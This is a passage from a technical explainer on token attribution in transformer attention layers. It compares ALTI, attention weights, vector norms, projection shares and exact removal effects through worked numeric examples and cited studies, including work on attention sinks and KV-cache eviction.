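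Scores also depend on how a contribution is divided among tokens. Splitting token B into two identical tokens, each supplying (0.5, 0.25), would raise their combined Euclidean score from 0.50 to 0.88 but leave their combined Manhattan score at 0.50. Splitting a vector that overshoots the output can raise the score under either measure. For example, (2, 0) scores zero, while two tokens supplying (1, 0) each score 1. Language models often split a word into several tokens, so a word's total score may depend partly on how the model splits it.

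### When every score is zero

Suppose an attention layer has only two tokens, which contribute the vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 0). Their sum, the output, is (1, 0), which has length 1. The first vector is 2 away from the output and the second is 3 away. Both distances exceed the cutoff of 1, so both scores are zero, and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero. ALTI therefore can't rank the tokens, even though the first clearly pushed the output in the direction it took. The same happens with Euclidean distance.

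The shares can become unreliable before they become undefined. If the tokens supply (1.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0), the output is again (1, 0). The first token scores 0.1, a tenth of the output's length, and the second scores zero, so the first gets a share of 100 per cent. Changing the vectors slightly, to (2, 0) and (−1, 0), would leave the output the same but make both scores zero and the shares undefined. Dividing by the total hides how small the scores are, so it is worth checking the total before trusting the shares. In the running example, the Manhattan scores add up to 0.55, a little over half the output's length.

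With Euclidean distance, at least one token must satisfy the condition above and score more than zero if the squared lengths of the tokens' vectors add up to less than 2||o||². This is because the dot products of the output with the tokens' vectors add up to ||o||². The squared lengths add up to 1.66 in the running example, which is below the limit of 2, but to 13 for (3, 0) and (−2, 0). So the shares can be undefined only when the tokens' vectors are long compared with the output that remains after they cancel. This is less likely in the full attention block, but a program that computes ALTI must still have a rule for handling it.

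### What the method assumes

ALTI treats the attention weights as fixed. It credits a token for what its value added to the output, but not for its key's effect on the weights. In the example, token A took 60 per cent of the attention, which B, C and D would otherwise have shared, but A's score doesn't include this effect on the other three. Other methods pass some credit to the weights. AttnLRP, as Arras and colleagues describe it, splits the credit equally wherever the layer multiplies an attention weight by a value, then traces the weight's half back to the queries and keys. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives a third each to the query, the key and the value. These equal splits are also simplifying conventions, but they allow a token to receive credit for attracting attention.

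Fixing the normalisation scale is a similar simplification. The decomposition is exact for the vectors the model computed, and is misleading only when used to predict what would happen with different ones. For example, in a model that normalises first, doubling a token's vector would double its content in ALTI's formula, apart from the constants, but would change almost nothing in the actual layer because the standard deviation would also double.

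ALTI also assumes that influence can't be negative. Chen and colleagues make this point about Ferrando and Voita's version, whose scores are non-negative by construction. A token that reduces the output gets the same zero as a token that received no attention. Cunningham and Cirone class ALTI among measures that capture only part of the geometry and miss how tokens' vectors interfere with one another. This criticism is slightly harsh, since the output already reflects the cancellation between vectors and ALTI measures every vector against the output. But the cutoff at zero discards which tokens caused the cancellation, information that Cunningham and Cirone's signed projection share keeps.

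The last assumption is that the more a vector resembles the output, the more it contributes to it, which holds when the vectors cancel little. Even then, the score measures contribution to the attention block's output, not to the model's prediction. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that ALTI doesn't take the final classifier into account, so it can't explain each class separately, whereas gradients can. If the prediction in the running example depended only on the second coordinate, where B and C cancel, ALTI would still give B 91 per cent and C nothing.

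## Comparison with attention weights, vector norms and projections

ALTI combines a token's attention weight with the length and direction of its value vector by measuring a distance. Other methods use the same ingredients without distances. The simplest uses the attention weight α alone. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply it by the length of the value vector, and the projection share of Cunningham and Cirone also includes direction. In the running example, the results are as follows, with ALTI's Manhattan shares for comparison:

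| Token | Attention weight α | Length α‖v‖ | Projection share | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0% |
| B | 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 91% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9% |

Token A ranks first by attention weight, but token B ranks first by every other measure. Those other measures differ on token C, which ranks second by vector norm and by projection but has a contribution of zero under ALTI.

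### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The models were LSTMs, older networks that read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer just before the classifier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared each word's weight with how sensitive the prediction was to that word and with how much the prediction changed when they deleted it. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for sensitivity and about 0.30 for deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the average was below 0.15 for both.

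Agreement with sensitivity was much higher, about 0.65 on both datasets, in a simpler model that processed each word separately. So part of the problem probably lay outside the attention layer. An LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on that word alone.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and very often found them. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they could move the attention to "was" and get the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

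Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected this second argument. They replied that a trained model computes its weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

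To test whether the weights carried any information, they trained a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation and had to use the weights it was given. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions but attend differently. On hospital records of anaemia patients, though, these alternative weights did as well as the LSTM's.

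Alternative weights are easy to find because different weights can produce the same weighted sum. In the running example, moving all the attention to D would leave the output at exactly (1, 0), so no later part of the model could respond differently. D didn't necessarily supply the output in the actual run, so Wiegreffe and Pinter seem right that the existence of an alternative proves little. But the example does show that one can't tell from the weights alone what a layer produced, or which token produced it.

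*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models sometimes use a word that the instructions forbid. In the range where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The paper cautions that attention weights are a routing signal and don't directly indicate which information the model used.

### Multiplying by the length of the value vector

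In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of its weighted value vector, α‖v‖. In the example, this length is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 for A and 0.25 × 4.47 ≈ 1.12 for B.

Across 992 Wikipedia passages processed by BERT, vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 per cent around their average. Length mattered most for tokens with little meaning. BERT gives a lot of attention to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but the vectors of these tokens are short. Among separator tokens, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so those that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

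The short vectors of separator tokens help explain why changing BERT's attention to these tokens hardly affected its predictions in earlier experiments. The researchers who ran those experiments suggested that a head attends to a separator when the head has nothing useful to add. That only works if the separator adds almost nothing, which is the case because its vector is so short.

BERT also seems to play down common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than less attention. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found that rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Rarer words therefore tended to have longer vectors. Excluding special tokens, full stops and commas narrowed the gap between the two correlations, to 0.69 and 0.28.

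One test used a model trained to translate German into English. It matched each English word with the German word that scored highest in an attention layer, by either attention weight or vector length, and compared the results with matches made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent by attention weight and 25.0 per cent by vector length. Two standard word-matching programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

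These figures are for matching each English word at the step where the model reads it. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead used the step where the model produces the word, the length of the weighted vectors still beat the attention weight in the best layer, with an error rate of 41.4 per cent against 47.7 per cent. But the layer with the longest weighted vectors had an error rate of 83.0 per cent. They left the reason open, but the early layers probably attend to the German source of the English word that the model has just read, so their matches are off by one word when scored against the next word. The long vectors in that layer would then reflect a match that this comparison did not test.

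The translation test also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. It measures agreement with human judgements of which words correspond, but a model could use other words in the sentence to choose its translation.

Length ignores direction, so A gets 0.30 in the small example even though it opposes the output. The four lengths add up to 2.03, although the output has length 1, because they include the parts of the vectors that cancel when added together.

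### Including direction: the projection share

The projection share measures how far a token's weighted value vector reaches along the direction of the output, as a fraction of the output's length. Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the tip of t onto the line through o and measures where it lands. The formula is

c = (o·t) / ‖o‖²

and it can also be written as a product of three factors:

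c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v)

In the example, the output is (1, 0), so a token's share is just the first entry of its weighted value vector. The factors are:

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 5.59 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The shares always add up to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to o and their dot products with o therefore add up to o·o = ‖o‖². A negative share means that the token's weighted vector points partly in the opposite direction to the output. B's share is 1.00 because the other tokens' contributions cancel out, with C and D together adding 0.30 and A subtracting 0.30.

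The formula also shows when attention weights can stand in for shares. A token's share equals its attention weight if the projection of its unweighted value vector onto the output's direction equals the output's length. If all the value vectors have the same projection, every share equals the corresponding weight, however much the vectors differ in other directions. Cunningham and Cirone state a stricter condition, that the vectors have similar lengths and all point the same way as the output. They show that LLaMA-3.1-8B is far from meeting it, with the cosine between value vectors and the output averaging about 0.01 across its heads and layers.

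Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) used the same normalised dot product before Cunningham and Cirone did. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, they used it to divide BERT's vector at each position among the original input, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) and the model's constants. Both groups chose the measure because it depends on both direction and relative size. Cunningham and Cirone apply it to single tokens and heads instead, and don't cite the earlier paper.

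A ranking of tokens within attention leaves out the other components of the vector that the model goes on to use, so a token can dominate the attention output and still supply only a modest part of that vector. Mickus and colleagues found that the attention layers' average share was no higher than 0.3 at any depth, while the feed-forward layers had 0.4 or more at most depths. The constants were the largest component at layer 11 and made up as much as 23 per cent of the final vector.

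Because the projection share is linear, it avoids several problems that affect ALTI. Splitting B into two identical tokens gives each a share of 0.50, which leaves their total unchanged. Adding up a token's vectors over the heads before computing the share gives the same result as adding up the shares afterwards, as long as every head's vector is compared with the output of the whole layer. When two tokens supply (3, 0) and (−2, 0), ALTI's shares are undefined, but the projection shares are 3 and −2.

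Constants get their own share. If the layer in the example adds the constant (0, −1), the output becomes (1, −1), and the shares are 0.50 for the constant, 0.375 for C, 0.25 for B, 0.025 for D and −0.15 for A. C overtakes B, as in ALTI, but here one can also see that half the output came from the constant rather than from any token.

The projection share is undefined when the output is zero and can be huge when the output is small. If two tokens contribute (30, 0) and (−29, 0), the output is (1, 0) and their shares are 30 and −29. These shares are correct, but if they were averaged with shares from other positions, this one position would dominate the average. The risk is greater when shares are computed for a single head, since many heads have near-zero output at many positions.

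Another problem is that the share ignores the part of each token's vector that is perpendicular to the output. These parts always sum to zero, so it is correct to leave them out when describing what the output contains, but they cancel only because all the tokens are present. For example, if one token supplies (1, 5) and another supplies (0, −5), the output is (1, 0) and their shares are 1 and 0, but without the second token's vector the output would have been (1, 5). In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cosines are so close to zero that a typical value vector is nearly perpendicular to the output, so the share ignores most of it.

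This is also why ALTI and the projection share disagree about C. Projection counts only C's 0.25 component along the output, whereas ALTI also penalises its 0.50 component at a right angle to the output. Neither measure is obviously wrong, because C supplied five times as much of the output as D, but it also supplied the 0.50 component that B cancelled.

### Removal tests in current language models

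Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the projection share identifies the tokens that a model needs. They used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ran the main tests on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and repeated them on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

For each head, they scored a token by averaging its contribution over its own position and all later ones. They compared four scores:

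- attention weight;
- attention weight times the length of the value vector;
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
- the absolute value of the projection share.

They then zeroed the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens layer by layer, so that changes in early layers affected the later ones. If a score measures influence well, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it only a little.

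On GSM8K, the projection share did best for every model and at every removal rate, and attention weight did worst. Taking the vectors' direction into account gave the largest improvement. The order was largely the same on FineWeb-Edu, except that the curve for attention weights in DeepSeek-7B had a different shape at low removal rates. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions also held up longest when low-scoring tokens were chosen for removal by projection share. The results are presented as graphs, without numbers for the size of the advantage or how much it varies.

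Dividing by the output's length brought a small gain. At any one position, that length is the same for every token and every head, so dividing by it can't change their order, only how much each position counts in the average. Cunningham and Cirone take the gain as a sign that each head's influence on the whole layer matters, but that doesn't follow from their formula.

Because the tests use absolute values, they can't show whether the sign of the share is informative, and the sign is the main thing the projection share offers that ALTI lacks. In the running example, the absolute shares are 1.00 for B, 0.30 for A, 0.25 for C and 0.05 for D, so A rises from last place to second. The improvement over length does show that vectors nearly at a right angle to the output matter less than their length suggests.

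Another variant ranked the tokens of all layers together instead of layer by layer. The projection share still did best in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

### Which factor matters most

Cunningham and Cirone also asked how much of the variation in projection shares one could predict from only some of the three factors. They multiplied the chosen factors together and fitted a straight line to the actual shares, using 5 million data points from LLaMA-3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu. The table gives the fraction of the variance that each product explains (R²):

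| Factors in the product | All tokens | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For all tokens except the first, attention weight is the best single factor, but it explains less than half of the variance. Multiplying it by length raises the share explained to 0.579, and multiplying it by the cosine raises it to 0.834. The results on GSM8K are similar, at 0.455 for attention weight alone and 0.863 for attention weight times the cosine.

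For ordinary tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for length recovers less of the projection share than a correction for direction would. This fits Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that value vectors within a head have nearly the same length in newer models, excluding attention sinks. Lengths vary more in BERT, so the two corrections may compare differently there.

The table shows which factors one can leave out and still get roughly the same projection share. Using all three would explain the share completely, because the share is their product by definition. The regression doesn't test whether the share is a good measure of influence. The evidence that it tracks what the model depends on comes from the removal tests.

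Projection shares are also somewhat more concentrated than attention weights. Cunningham and Cirone measured this with entropy, which is lower when fewer tokens have most of the total. Without the first token, entropy in LLaMA-3.1-8B was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for weights times length and 2.27 for absolute projection shares. If they used natural logarithms, the drop from 2.61 to 2.27 is roughly the difference between an equal split among 14 tokens and one among 10.

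### Attention sinks

The first token of a text is the hardest case for all these measures. According to Cunningham and Cirone, it receives an average of 0.708 of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B across layers, heads and positions, but its average projection share is only 0.142.

In the table these figures come from, the rows for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter LLaMA models are identical in every column, although another table lists different entropies for the two models. One row is probably a copying error, so the figures may not belong to the 8-billion model. Cunningham and Cirone also write that direction reduces the first token's importance further than length alone does. That is true in the two identical rows, where length-weighted attention is 0.159 and the projection share is 0.142, but not in the 1-billion-parameter model, where they are 0.147 and 0.243. The two columns aren't really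 comparable anyway, because attention times length, as the paper defines it, is a length and not a fraction of a total. Comparing attention with projection share is safer, and the share is much lower than attention in all three rows.

Earlier explanations of attention sinks focused on the length of value vectors. A head that has nothing to add can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, as heads in BERT do with separator tokens. Cunningham and Cirone found that direction matters too. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another.

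The sink has a positive average share even though it opposes the other tokens, because with enough attention it makes up most of what is left in the output. Suppose its value vector is a fifth as long as the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors and has a cosine of −0.2 with that average. Its share of the head's output is then −0.01 with 30 per cent of the attention, zero with 50 per cent, 0.12 with 70 per cent and 0.82 with 90 per cent. An average over many heads and positions mixes cases where the sink slightly weakens the output with cases where the output is very small and the sink supplies nearly all of it.

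Cunningham and Cirone tested whether LLaMA-3.1-8B uses the sink's vector by gradually shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This suggests that the model does use the vector, since shrinking it should have made little difference if it only absorbed spare attention.

Cunningham and Cirone believe that the sink cancels noise, and they compare it to a stabilising brake. A head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens, and their contributions add up because the tokens' vectors point in broadly similar directions. A sink whose vector points the other way cancels part of that total.

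This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the sink's vector matters. They show that the smallest head outputs lie outside the cone that contains 90 per cent of the other tokens' value vectors, and that these outputs fall inside the cone when they set the sink's vector to zero. The move inside the cone is nearly bound to happen, because without the sink the output is a weighted sum of the other vectors alone, and such a sum tends to lie among them.

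The rise in perplexity may also have a simpler explanation. In LLaMA models, the first token is a start marker that is the same in every text and can't attend to later tokens, so its value vector in each head is constant, much like a learned bias. Earlier researchers had described sinks this way. Removing a constant that was present throughout training would probably harm the model, whatever the constant was for.

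Cunningham and Cirone also point out that a head's output isn't smallest when the sink has all the attention. With the numbers above, the output is shortest when the sink has about 93 per cent, where its length is 0.185 (taking the average of the others as 1), compared with 0.200 at 100 per cent. They attribute this dip to the opposing directions. But by the condition they derive in an appendix, it occurs whenever the sink's relative length exceeds its cosine with the others, so a sink at a right angle to them would also produce a dip, though a shallower one, with its minimum at about 96 per cent.

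Sinks also affect how to interpret the removal tests. In their main tests, Cunningham and Cirone never removed sinks, which they identified as tokens with a cosine above 0.95 with the first token. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest projection shares did damage more gradually. A score does well in this test if removing its top tokens does a lot of damage, so attention weights did best here. Cunningham and Cirone instead treat the result as a failure of attention weights, on the grounds that they pick out tokens without meaning.

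Whether to exclude sinks depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who wants to know which words of a text influenced the model has good reason to leave out a start marker. With sinks excluded, the projection share best measures influence among meaningful tokens, but this does not show that it is the best measure of which tokens the model depends on.

Length-based scores have the same difficulty in practice. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* multiplies attention by the Manhattan length of the value vector to decide which tokens a model can drop from memory. This beat two methods based on attention alone on 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks when half of the tokens were kept, depending on the model and which of the two methods it was compared with. But sinks score so low that the procedure would discard them, so the paper keeps the first few tokens regardless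 of their scores, because losing them would shift attention among the rest.

### The objections to distance

Cunningham and Cirone prefer projection to ALTI's distance. They argue that distance can't distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it, and that there is no principled way to turn distances into shares of a meaningful total.

The formula they criticise is the unweighted comparison, not ALTI's. Their appendix defines the distance as ‖o − vW‖₁, where W is the output matrix, whereas Ferrando and colleagues apply the attention weight first. The objections may still hold for the weighted version, but they have to be checked against it.

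The first objection is partly right. A's vector is at a distance of 1.30 from the output and opposes it. A token that supplied (2.30, 0) would be equally far away but would strongly reinforce the output. ALTI gives both tokens zero because both vectors lie beyond its cutoff. Below the cutoff, though, Euclidean distance rules out opposing vectors, and Manhattan distance usually does. A positive ALTI score is therefore fairly good evidence that a token reinforced the output, but a score of zero could mean several things besides opposition.

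The second objection is wrong for Euclidean distance, provided one also knows the length of each token's vector. Expanding the squared distance d² = ‖o − t‖² and rearranging gives

c = (‖o‖² + ‖t‖² − d²) / (2‖o‖²)

The left side is the projection share. For B, the formula gives (1 + 1.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 1.00, and for A it gives (1 + 0.09 − 1.69) / 2 = −0.30. These values match the table, including their signs, and the shares add up to 1 across all tokens. Distance and projection are therefore more closely related than the objections suggest. Combining the distance with the length of the token's vector recovers the information that the distance alone seems to lack.

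ALTI actually uses Manhattan distance, which has no such identity, and its shares are true fractions of the output's length only when nothing cancels. Value vectors often oppose one another in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the objection to the published method is partly justified.

The tokens' projections add up to a simple total, but they are sensitive to unusually large entries, which was one of Ferrando and colleagues' reasons for choosing Manhattan distance. Each entry counts in proportion to the square of the output's value there. If an output has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1, the large entry accounts for half of the total divided among the tokens, but 9 per cent of the output's Manhattan length. Cunningham and Cirone don't examine whether a few entries dominate their shares in this way.

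They also don't directly compare projection with ALTI's distance-based method. Their removal tests include attention weights and two length-based scores, but no distance-based score. The tests support adding direction to weight and length, which ALTI also does, but they don't show that projection is a better way to add it than distance.

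## Comparison with token removal and gradients

Distances, lengths and projections describe the sum an attention layer computed. They don't show what the layer would have produced without a given token, which is often what people mean when they ask whether the token mattered. For one token in one head, a short formula gives the exact answer, and it contains the same distance the nearest-value method uses. Gradients, which measure the effect of small changes, lead to almost the same formula.

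### The exact effect of removing one token

Softmax gives token j the weight αⱼ = eⱼ/Z, where eⱼ is the exponential of its score and Z is the total over all tokens. Removing token j leaves the other exponentials as they were but lowers the total to Z − eⱼ, which equals Z(1 − αⱼ). Every other weight αᵢ therefore grows to αᵢ/(1 − αⱼ), and the output becomes

(o − αⱼvⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

Subtracting the original output o from this gives the movement:

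αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

The length of this vector is the removal effect. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives it for one head. An index is misprinted in one of the paper's theorems but correct in the proof. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) gives the clearest step-by-step proof.

In the running example, token A has a weight of 0.60 and its value vector is at a distance of 1.5 from the output, so its removal effect is 0.60/0.40 × 1.5 = 2.25. Without A, the other three weights grow by a factor of 2.5 and the output moves from (1, 0) to (3.25, 0). The removal effects of B, C and D are 1.20, 0.58 and 0. A has the largest effect because removing it increases the attention on B's long value vector, but ALTI gives A no share.

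The formula holds because the output lies on the line segment between vⱼ and mⱼ, the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Removing token j moves the output along this segment to mⱼ, so the removal effect is the distance from the output to mⱼ. The nearest-value method measures the distance from the output to vⱼ. For A, the removal effect is 2.25 and the distance to A's value vector is 1.5, which add up to the segment's length of 3.75.

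Removing a token is therefore equivalent to keeping its attention weight and replacing its value vector with the average of the others. This means a component shared by all the value vectors, such as a value bias, has no effect on the result.

### Farthest instead of nearest

If two tokens have the same attention weight, the one whose value vector is farther from the output has the larger removal effect. The nearest-value method ranks them in the opposite order.

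*ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) proves that when a head attends equally to all its tokens, so that its output is the plain average of their value vectors, removing the token whose value vector is nearest that average changes the output least. The paper recommends discarding such tokens first because they are nearly redundant, but the nearest-value method would call the same token the most influential.

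The two rankings agree when one token has nearly all the attention. Its value vector is then close to the output, but the factor α/(1 − α) is large enough to compensate. For example, the factor is 19 at a weight of 0.95. If the line from vⱼ to mⱼ has length 1, the value vector is only 0.05 from the output, but removing the token moves the output by 0.95. This is the only case in which closeness is reasonable evidence of influence, and removal confirms it. When attention is spread out, the factor is roughly the attention weight, so a token needs both weight and distance to score highly. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) likewise treats a token as important only if it gets a non-negligible amount of attention and its value differs meaningfully from the output.

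### Discarding stored tokens to save memory

Most of the work on this formula comes from engineers who want language models to use less memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This KV cache grows with the text and can take up more memory than the model itself. One way to shrink it is to discard the tokens that matter least, which requires a score for each token.

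Older methods score tokens by attention alone. CAOTE, by Goel and colleagues, rescales the scores from one of these methods to sum to 1 and uses them in place of α in the removal formula. This lets them test directly whether the distance between value and output adds anything. They tested CAOTE on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks that includes question answering, summarising and code completion. Llama 3.1-8B processed each document in blocks of 128 tokens and could store at most 2,048 tokens, so it had to discard tokens permanently along the way.

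With the full cache, the model scored an average of 49.20. With H2O, which adds up the attention each token has received, it scored 16.89, and Goel and colleagues raised this to 33.31 by including the distance. Including the distance in SnapKV, a stronger attention-based method, only raised the score from 39.60 to 40.05. The distance seems to help most when the attention score is a poor guide to which tokens to keep.

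Another version, which needs less compute, replaces the output in the formula with the plain average of the stored value vectors. It should predict changes in the output less accurately, yet it scored slightly higher, at 34.07 with H2O and 40.73 with SnapKV, so benchmark accuracy is a rather indirect test of the formula.

Park and colleagues also dropped the attention factor from this version, which needs less computation, leaving only the distance from the average. On RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and combine information in long texts, the distance alone did better for all 11 models and both cache sizes they tested. Llama 3.1-8B with 2,048 stored tokens kept 88.1 per cent of its full-cache accuracy, compared with 78.8 per cent with the attention factor. The advantage mostly disappeared for the two Llama models on LongBench.

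Attention weights can still be relevant to influence. A memory-saving method has to guess which tokens the model will need later, and the attention a token gets now doesn't reliably predict this. But someone explaining an output the model has already produced knows the weights that went into it and has no reason to leave them out.

Go and Park reduce the guesswork by letting the model start its answer before they discard any tokens from the cache. They skip tokens that only serve formatting, such as articles and punctuation, and compute the removal effect at the first word with real content. They also multiply o − vⱼ by the head's block of the output matrix, so that the score measures the change in the head's contribution to the attention layer's output. With a tenth of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9 on RULER, compared with 93.9 with the full cache. Most of the benefit on RULER came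 from deciding how much memory to give each head. Taking the token scores from the prompt instead of the answer lowered the result by 0.6 points, and taking the head scores from the prompt as well lowered it by 11.2 points in total. The token scores mattered more on a code-writing benchmark, where they accounted for 5.5 of the 9.8 points lost.

The formula is exact only within one layer. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the layer's queries, keys and values stay the same. Removing a token from an early layer changes the vectors that later layers receive, and the formula does not account for these changes.

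### Removing several tokens

The effect of removing a group of tokens isn't the sum of their separate effects. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact formula for a group J with total attention weight P:

movement = Σⱼ αⱼ(o − vⱼ) / (1 − P), summed over the tokens in J

The terms can cancel or reinforce one another, and dividing by 1 − P makes the movement larger as the group's share of the attention grows.

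Removing one token at a time understates the influence of any content that several tokens share. Suppose two tokens have the same value vector and a weight of 0.45 each, while a third token has a weight of 0.10 and a value vector at a distance of 1 from theirs. Removing one duplicate moves the output by only 0.08, because most of its attention weight shifts to the other. Removing the third token moves the output by 0.10, so the third token ranks first, even though removing both duplicates would move the output by 0.90. Deletion tests on whole models have the same problem.

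To save memory, the goal is to remove the group of tokens whose removal does the least damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding this group is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, and they score tokens separately instead. They show that there is a limit to how much worse the result can be than the best group if the candidates' vectors o − vⱼ all point roughly the same way, so that they can't cancel. This condition held in 91 per cent of the combinations of layer, head and position they checked in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 77 per cent in a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The guarantee is loose, typically allowing about ten times the smallest possible damage, but on groups small enough to search completely, the typical result was within 16 per cent of the best.

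With Llama-3.1-8B and 5 per cent of the cache, their method scored 82.00 on RULER texts of 128,000 tokens, compared with 79.57 for SnapKV and 84.84 for the full cache. The gain over SnapKV came mainly from two tasks in which the model must find a hidden piece of text.

This success is only partly reassuring for attribution. Tokens chosen for removal have tiny attention weights, so they interact little through the factor 1 − P, but influential tokens may have large weights, which makes their interactions matter more.

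Tokens with small attention weights can together have a noticeable effect on the attention output. *MomentKV* reports a test in which LLaMA-3-8B kept 128 of 4,096 tokens, chosen by H2O. The discarded tokens had received less than 8 per cent of the attention on average, but removing them changed the attention output by more than 20 per cent of its length. The paper attributes this to direction, since the average value vector of the discarded tokens was nearly at a right angle to that of the kept ones. If the two averages had the same length, though, a right angle would give a change of only about 12 per cent, so differences in length probably contributed too.

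### Removal without rescaling, and Value Zeroing

One can also remove token j's value vector and leave all the attention weights unchanged. The output then becomes o − αⱼvⱼ, so it moves a distance of exactly αⱼ‖vⱼ‖, which is Kobayashi and colleagues' length measure.

The length measure is therefore already a removal measure, but one without rescaling. The removed token keeps its share of attention but adds nothing to the output. With rescaling, the other tokens receive that share. A's effect is 2.25 with rescaling but only 0.30 without, because most of A's influence comes from the attention it takes from other tokens. D's effect is 0.05 without rescaling but zero with it, because the rescaled contributions of the other tokens completely make up for the loss of D.

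Cunningham and Cirone's removal tests set value vectors to zero without rescaling the remaining attention weights. When a single token is removed this way, the length of its weighted value vector predicts exactly how far the output moves, yet the projection share better predicted the damage to the model. One possible reason is that they removed many tokens together. In a large group, the parts of the tokens' vectors perpendicular to the output tend to cancel, while positive parts along the output add up.

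Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, extend this kind of removal to a whole layer. Their method, Value Zeroing, works as follows:

1. Run the layer normally and record its output at each position.
2. Replace token j's value vector with zeros in every head, leaving all queries and keys unchanged.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, normalisation and feed-forward layer.
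4. At each position, measure the cosine distance between the new output and the old one, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

Repeating this for every token gives a table of how much each position depends on each token. Mohebbi and colleagues leave the queries and keys unchanged because changing a token's input vector would also change the attention weights. They would then be explaining a different attention pattern from the one they want to explain.

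Value Zeroing's main advantage over ALTI and the length measures is that it includes the feed-forward sublayer, which holds most of a layer's parameters and can amplify or suppress what attention supplied. It also doesn't need to hold the normalisation scale fixed. However, it takes more computation, because it recomputes each layer n times for a text of n tokens.

Cosine distance ignores changes in length. If it were applied directly to the attention output in the example, A would score zero, because blanking its value vector lengthens the output from (1, 0) to (1.30, 0) without turning it. This problem is smaller in a full layer, because the residual connection adds the position's old vector. With an old vector of (0, 1), the sum would turn slightly, from (1, 1) to (1.30, 1), and A would score 0.008.

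Zero isn't a neutral replacement either. If all the value vectors share a large component, setting any one of them to zero removes some of that component in proportion to the token's attention weight. A token can therefore get a high score even if it contributes nothing that distinguishes it from the others. Replacing the value vector with the average of the others would avoid this, but that is the same as removing the token and rescaling the remaining attention weights.

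### The gradient of a token's attention score

Instead of removing a token, one can change its attention score slightly and see how fast the output moves. Raising token j's score by a small amount ε raises its weight by about εαⱼ(1 − αⱼ) and lowers every other weight αᵢ by about εαᵢαⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the value vectors, adding them up and dividing by ε gives the gradient of the output with respect to the score:

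∂o/∂sⱼ = αⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The output moves towards vⱼ, at a speed that depends on the token's weight and its distance from the output. The table compares the length of this gradient with the two kinds of removal:

| Token | Distance from v to o | Removal with rescaling | Removal without rescaling | Score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
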